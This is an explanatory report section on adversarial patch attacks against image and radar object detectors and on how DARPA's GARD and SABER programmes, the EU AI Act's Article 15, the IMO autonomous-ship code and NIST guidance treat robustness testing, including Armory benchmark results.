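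Researchers have also attacked detectors that search synthetic aperture radar images, which are built from echoes received by a moving aircraft or satellite and can be made at night and through cloud. Zhang, Qin and Wang (2026), in *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection*, dimmed part of each ship in such images and reduced a YOLOv5 detector's mAP from 97.9 to 37.2 per cent. The share of ships missed rose from 4 to 41 per cent, and false detections rose to about one per image. The best older patch reduced mAP only to 64.0 per cent, but the comparison was uneven because the older patches were placed at random and the new one was placed on the ships. The researchers suggest that a jamming signal could produce the same effect, but they tested only edited images. The result doesn't undermine the presence check at a port, which relies on a radar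 track rather than a detector that searches radar images.

Every hull patch in the port study was digital too. The overhead work on cars gives some idea of what printing can change. Shrestha and colleagues photographed printed decals on model cars, and none of their 21 valid attempts succeeded. They point out that this result only puts the success rate below 13.3 per cent, so it doesn't rule out the 12.1 per cent they saw in simulation.

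Woo and Lee printed full-size patches and filmed real cars from a tall building and a drone. In their digital test, strips laid around the car lowered the detector's confidence the most, by 86 per cent, compared with 73 per cent for a patch on the roof. In the street scene with printed patches, the roof patch worked better. It reduced confidence to between 20 and 34 per cent of its normal level, while the strips reduced it only to between 43 and 75 per cent. A port that used digital tests to decide which patches to guard against could therefore prepare for the wrong one.

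## What government test programmes and rules require

A government may ask an operator to show that a camera system resists attack before it goes into service. The evidence could be a score on labelled images, a result on a detector benchmark or a trial of the whole vehicle. Official programmes and rules differ in which of these they require, and several leave the choice to the developer.

### GARD and its test software

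In February 2019, the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds military research, launched a programme called Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD). To explain the danger, DARPA (2019) described a stop sign that a model had read as a 45 mph limit, and wrote that a self-driving car would accelerate through such a sign. This prediction went beyond the evidence, because the example matches Eykholt and colleagues' stickers, which fooled classifiers but not the two object detectors that the Illinois group tried.

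In *GARD*, an undated programme summary, DARPA wrote that robustness evaluations often focus on "simplistic measures that may not be relevant to security". It promised to test new defences in realistic scenarios instead. Researchers from Two Six Technologies, IBM, MITRE, the University of Chicago and Google built the evaluation tools, and DARPA (2021) announced their public release that December. The tools include the APRICOT photographs of printed patches and Armory, software that runs a chosen attack against a chosen defence and records the scores.

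Each entry in Armory's *Scenarios* states what the attacker wants, what the attacker can change and which scores count. This is close to what Gilmer and colleagues had asked of security papers. In one early scenario, a program sorts aerial photographs into 45 types of scene, and a person at most glances at the results. The attacker may therefore make changes that a quick glance would miss, but must use the same perturbation on every photograph, because a physical attacker couldn't compute a new one each time.

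Armory began with classification. The first scenarios covered aerial photographs, speech and video clips, along with poisoned training data for a traffic-sign classifier. The dates in the scenario list are those of the latest update, but Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of armory-testbed*, a copy of the release notes, gives the order in which tasks arrived. Together they give a latest possible date for each:

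| Armory version | New vision tasks | In place by |
|---|---|---|
| 0.12.1 | Object detection in satellite images and in the APRICOT photographs | December 2020 |
| 0.14.0 | Object detection and tracking of one pedestrian in simulated streets | January 2022 |
| 0.16.0 | Tracking of several pedestrians, and detection from overhead | October 2022 |

Armory also included CIFAR-10, which is used in the worked example on its welcome page. But the scenario list put CIFAR-10 under "Academic Scenarios", separate from the scenarios that described an attacker. A CIFAR-10 score would therefore not meet GARD's aim, but a detector benchmark with a realistic attacker could. A field trial would go further than Armory, which works on stored images and video. According to Ecosyste.ms, the developers have since deprecated Armory in favour of a successor, armory-library.

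### Detection and tracking results from Armory

The published tables cover standard attacks and simple defences such as JPEG compression, but not the new defences that GARD funded. They are still useful because they include results for some of the same tasks under different rules.

In one comparison, patches drawn into photographs by software were more effective than printed ones. The DAPRICOT dataset contains photographs of green screens in 15 real scenes, with the lighting recorded so that software can draw any patch into the green area. The attacks were meant to make the detector report a chosen object at the patch's position. Projected gradient descent confined to the patch succeeded in 99 per cent of attempts, and Robust DPatch, which also simulates changes of view, succeeded in 56 per cent. Average precision for these phantom objects, where a higher score means a more successful attack,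 was 91 and 64 per cent respectively. On the photographs of printed patches in APRICOT, a detector of the same design scored 5.7 per cent.

Printing is only one possible reason for that gap. The APRICOT patches came from attacks on three different detectors and could not be adjusted after printing, whereas the rendered patches targeted the model under test. Even so, the rendered result would be a very poor forecast for the printed patches.

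Armory scores each type of error separately for simulated streets. The next table, from Armory's *CARLA Object Detection Baseline Evaluations*, covers two detectors without defences. One received only the camera image, and the other also received the distance to each point in the scene.

| Input and attack | mAP (%) | Objects missed (%) | Wrong class (%) | Phantoms per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
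| Camera, no attack | 79 | 16 | 3 | 4.1 |
| Camera, Robust DPatch | 72 | 32 | 3 | 4.8 |
| Camera, Adversarial Patch | 38 | 40 | 3 | 42.6 |
| Camera and distance, no attack | 90 | 3 | 3 | 1.0 |
| Camera and distance, Robust DPatch | 81 | 13 | 3 | 4.8 |
| Camera and distance, Adversarial Patch | 50 | 21 | 4 | 22.6 |

Robust DPatch lowered the camera detector's mAP by 7 points, against 41 for Adversarial Patch, but the two were much closer on missed objects. The share of objects missed rose from 16 per cent to 32 per cent under Robust DPatch and 40 per cent under Adversarial Patch. The attacks differed most in phantoms, which are detections of objects that are not there. For a vehicle that must not hit anything, the share of missed objects matters more than mAP, and a rule that required only mAP would hide it.

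These percentages are rough because the test set had only 20 images. Armory's other published tests in simulated streets and overhead scenes used between 10 and 31 images.

How much the distance data help also depends on what the attacker may change. In the January 2022 version, the attacker could alter only the colours. Across three patch sizes, the camera detector's mAP roughly halved, from 38–48 per cent to 17–24 per cent, while the combined detector lost only 2 to 4 points. Armory's later rules let the attacker alter the distances too, and Robust DPatch then lowered the combined detector's mAP by 9 points and the camera detector's by 7. The developers had also replaced the scenes and retrained the detectors, so the rule change may not explain the whole difference. The result is still consistent with the warning from the road experiments that a second sensor helps least against an attacker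 who can deceive both.

In the tracking test with one pedestrian, a tracker had to follow the person through a video while a patch with a fixed pattern was in view. Armory's *CARLA Video Tracking Baseline Evaluation* reports that the average overlap (IoU) between the tracker's box and the person, over 20 videos, fell from 0.52 without an attack to 0.15 with one. Compressing the video raised the score under attack only to 0.17 and lowered the score without an attack to 0.45.

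For several pedestrians, Armory uses a score called HOTA, which combines two accuracies at each IoU level and then averages over the levels:

$$\text{HOTA} = \sqrt{\text{DetA} \times \text{AssA}}$$

DetA measures how well the tracker finds people, and AssA measures how well it keeps each track on the same person. If a tracker has a DetA of 0.81 and an attack cuts its AssA from 0.81 to 0.25, HOTA falls from 0.81 to 0.45 even though detection is unchanged. An evaluator checking for the tracker hijacking that Jia and colleagues described would need to see AssA separately, because HOTA doesn't show whether detection or association failed.

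Armory tests models on images and video, and it describes the attacker better than most benchmarks do. None of its scenarios includes a planner or brakes, so it can't measure stop-sign violation rates, as Wang and colleagues did.

### SABER and systems in the field

DARPA's next programme, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), addresses a gap left by Armory. In its description of SABER, DARPA says that researchers have usually tested patches and similar attacks under "relatively pristine control", and that the risks to fielded systems "remain largely unknown". Nathaniel Bastian, the programme manager, said that no well-developed capability exists for assessing AI systems already in service.

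According to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), a red team will attack autonomous ground and aerial systems that the military could deploy within one to three years. Sherman (2025), in *DARPA aims to develop new framework for operational testing of AI-enabled systems*, reports that DARPA announced the programme on 29 January 2025. The formal call for proposals, *HR001125S0009 SABER*, followed on 12 March and covers ground and air autonomy, but not boats. AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics, reported that the programme would last about two years in four stages.

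DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) gives the most specific information. The test systems are a ground vehicle with colour cameras and lidar, and a drone with colour and thermal cameras. DARPA will give the red team different amounts of information about these systems so that it can compare levels of access. The team will include people who design physical adversarial objects and people who break into computer networks.

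One bidder asked DARPA whether the red team had to defeat every sensor all the time or only one. DARPA replied only that the team would "need to consider effects on multiple sensors". That leaves unclear whether an attack would count as successful if, for example, a patch blinded the colour camera but the lidar still stopped the vehicle.

Only a trial of the complete system fits SABER's purpose. A detector benchmark could at most help the team choose which attacks to try, and a CIFAR-10 score would be irrelevant. These documents set out what DARPA thinks is missing and how it plans to address it, but they contain no results that would show how vulnerable such vehicles are.

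### Article 15 of the EU's AI Act

The two DARPA programmes fund research and impose no duties on manufacturers. The EU's AI Act of 2024 imposes duties on them for uses of AI that it classes as high-risk. Article 15 requires such systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to maintain it throughout their working life. They must also be as resilient as possible to faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. The article gives backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve this.

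The article explicitly mentions adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model err. Where appropriate, developers must take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks that use them. The article lists tampering with training data separately, so it would cover the trigger flag at Plymouth as well as a patch.

The article gives no perturbation cap, list of attacks or pass mark. Other parts of the Act narrow these choices a little. Article 9 requires developers to test against measures and thresholds set beforehand and suited to the system's purpose. Article 13 requires the instructions for use to state the tested level of robustness and foreseeable circumstances that could affect it.

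A CIFAR-10 score would be weak evidence that a harbour camera meets these requirements, because the camera's job isn't to sort tiny pictures into ten classes. A detector benchmark on harbour scenes would be better evidence, and a field trial better still, particularly for fail-safe plans. But the text doesn't require a trial or rule out relying on a benchmark alone. It also doesn't specify whether "appropriate" resistance to a patch means that the detector still finds the boat or that the vessel stops safely when the detector misses it.

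These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that came into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws. Even then, Article 15 will not apply directly to many of the systems in the earlier sections. The table follows the Act as adopted in 2024, with the new dates.

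| System | How Article 15 applies |
|---|---|
| Sign recognition in a car | Not directly. The EU must take it into account when it writes new vehicle rules |
| Equipment under the EU's marine equipment law | Not directly, for the same reason |
| AI safety component in a recreational boat | Directly, if the boat needs an outside safety assessment, from August 2028 |
| Port security camera | Unclear. The listed uses include road traffic but don't name ports |
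| System used only for military purposes | Not at all |

Vehicle rules will determine what a carmaker has to show about its sign recognition. They may adopt the wording of Article 15, add a specific test or do neither for some years, so the carmaker can't assume that the system must satisfy the article from August 2028.

### The code for autonomous ships

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), which regulates shipping internationally, has been writing a code for autonomous surface ships. Its timetable called for a voluntary code in May 2026 and a binding one by July 2030, which would take effect on 1 January 2032. Until then, the code can bind a ship only if the country where the ship is registered chooses to enforce it.

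The drafts set goals instead of tests. The owner describes how and where the ship will operate and assesses the risks. The owner must then satisfy the country of registration that the ship can navigate safely within those limits, and plan a safe state for it to fall back to outside them. The ship needs enough awareness of its surroundings to avoid collisions, whichever sensors it uses. The drafts rely on the owner to manage cyber security risk in line with the IMO's existing guidance.

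An owner could offer a detector benchmark as part of this evidence, but a trial at sea fits the goals much better because they concern the ship. A CIFAR-10 score has almost no bearing on them. The drafts don't specify whether the trial must include an attacker, so a country could accept a ship that had avoided every vessel in a month of ordinary traffic, even if none of those vessels carried an adversarial patch or sent false AIS messages.

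The international collision regulations, which are binding and date from 1972, require every vessel to keep a proper lookout by sight, hearing and all other available means that suit the conditions. They contain no test for software, but the requirement to use all available means counts against relying on one camera when the vessel also has a working radar. The code is meant for cargo ships on international voyages, so it would not cover a small boat like Bauza.

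### General rules and prescribed tests

The best argument for general wording is that attacks change faster than laws. In January 2022, Robust DPatch was Armory's standard attack on its street scenes. If a rule had prescribed that attack, the required test would have shown a fall in mAP from 79 to 72 per cent for the camera detector in the table above. The developers soon added a newer patch method, which lowered the same detector's mAP to 38 per cent on the same images. Such a rule would also now refer to software that its developers have deprecated. Article 15 would cover both attacks without being reworded.

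A fixed test also encourages developers to prepare for that test. DARPA gave this as a reason for GARD, saying that existing defences were effective only against particular attacks.

Because the wording is general, two manufacturers can both claim "appropriate" robustness on evidence that nobody can compare. One might report mAP under a patch in a corner of the picture, and the other the share of frames in which a sign disappears. In its voluntary taxonomy of March 2025, NIST notes that published research results are also often impossible to compare, because reliable benchmarks are lacking and papers use different assumptions and methods. NIST advises testing defences against attackers who know about them and adapt, but the taxonomy sets no requirement that a system could pass or fail. A CIFAR-10 leaderboard and a detector benchmark can each provide comparable results within their own task,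 but adapting the attack means changing the test for each defence, which makes the results somewhat less comparable.

Under the AI Act, European standards bodies can write detailed technical standards, and the law presumes that a developer who follows an officially recognised one complies with the requirements it covers. The goal stays in the law, while engineers can revise the test as attacks improve, similar to the retesting that the RED-AI checklist calls for. This works only if the standard specifies what developers must report as well as which attacks they run. For a detector, Armory's separate counts of missed, relabelled and phantom objects would be a sensible minimum. Developers would also need a control with a plain patch, which Armory's published tables lack, and a measure of whether the vehicle stopped.
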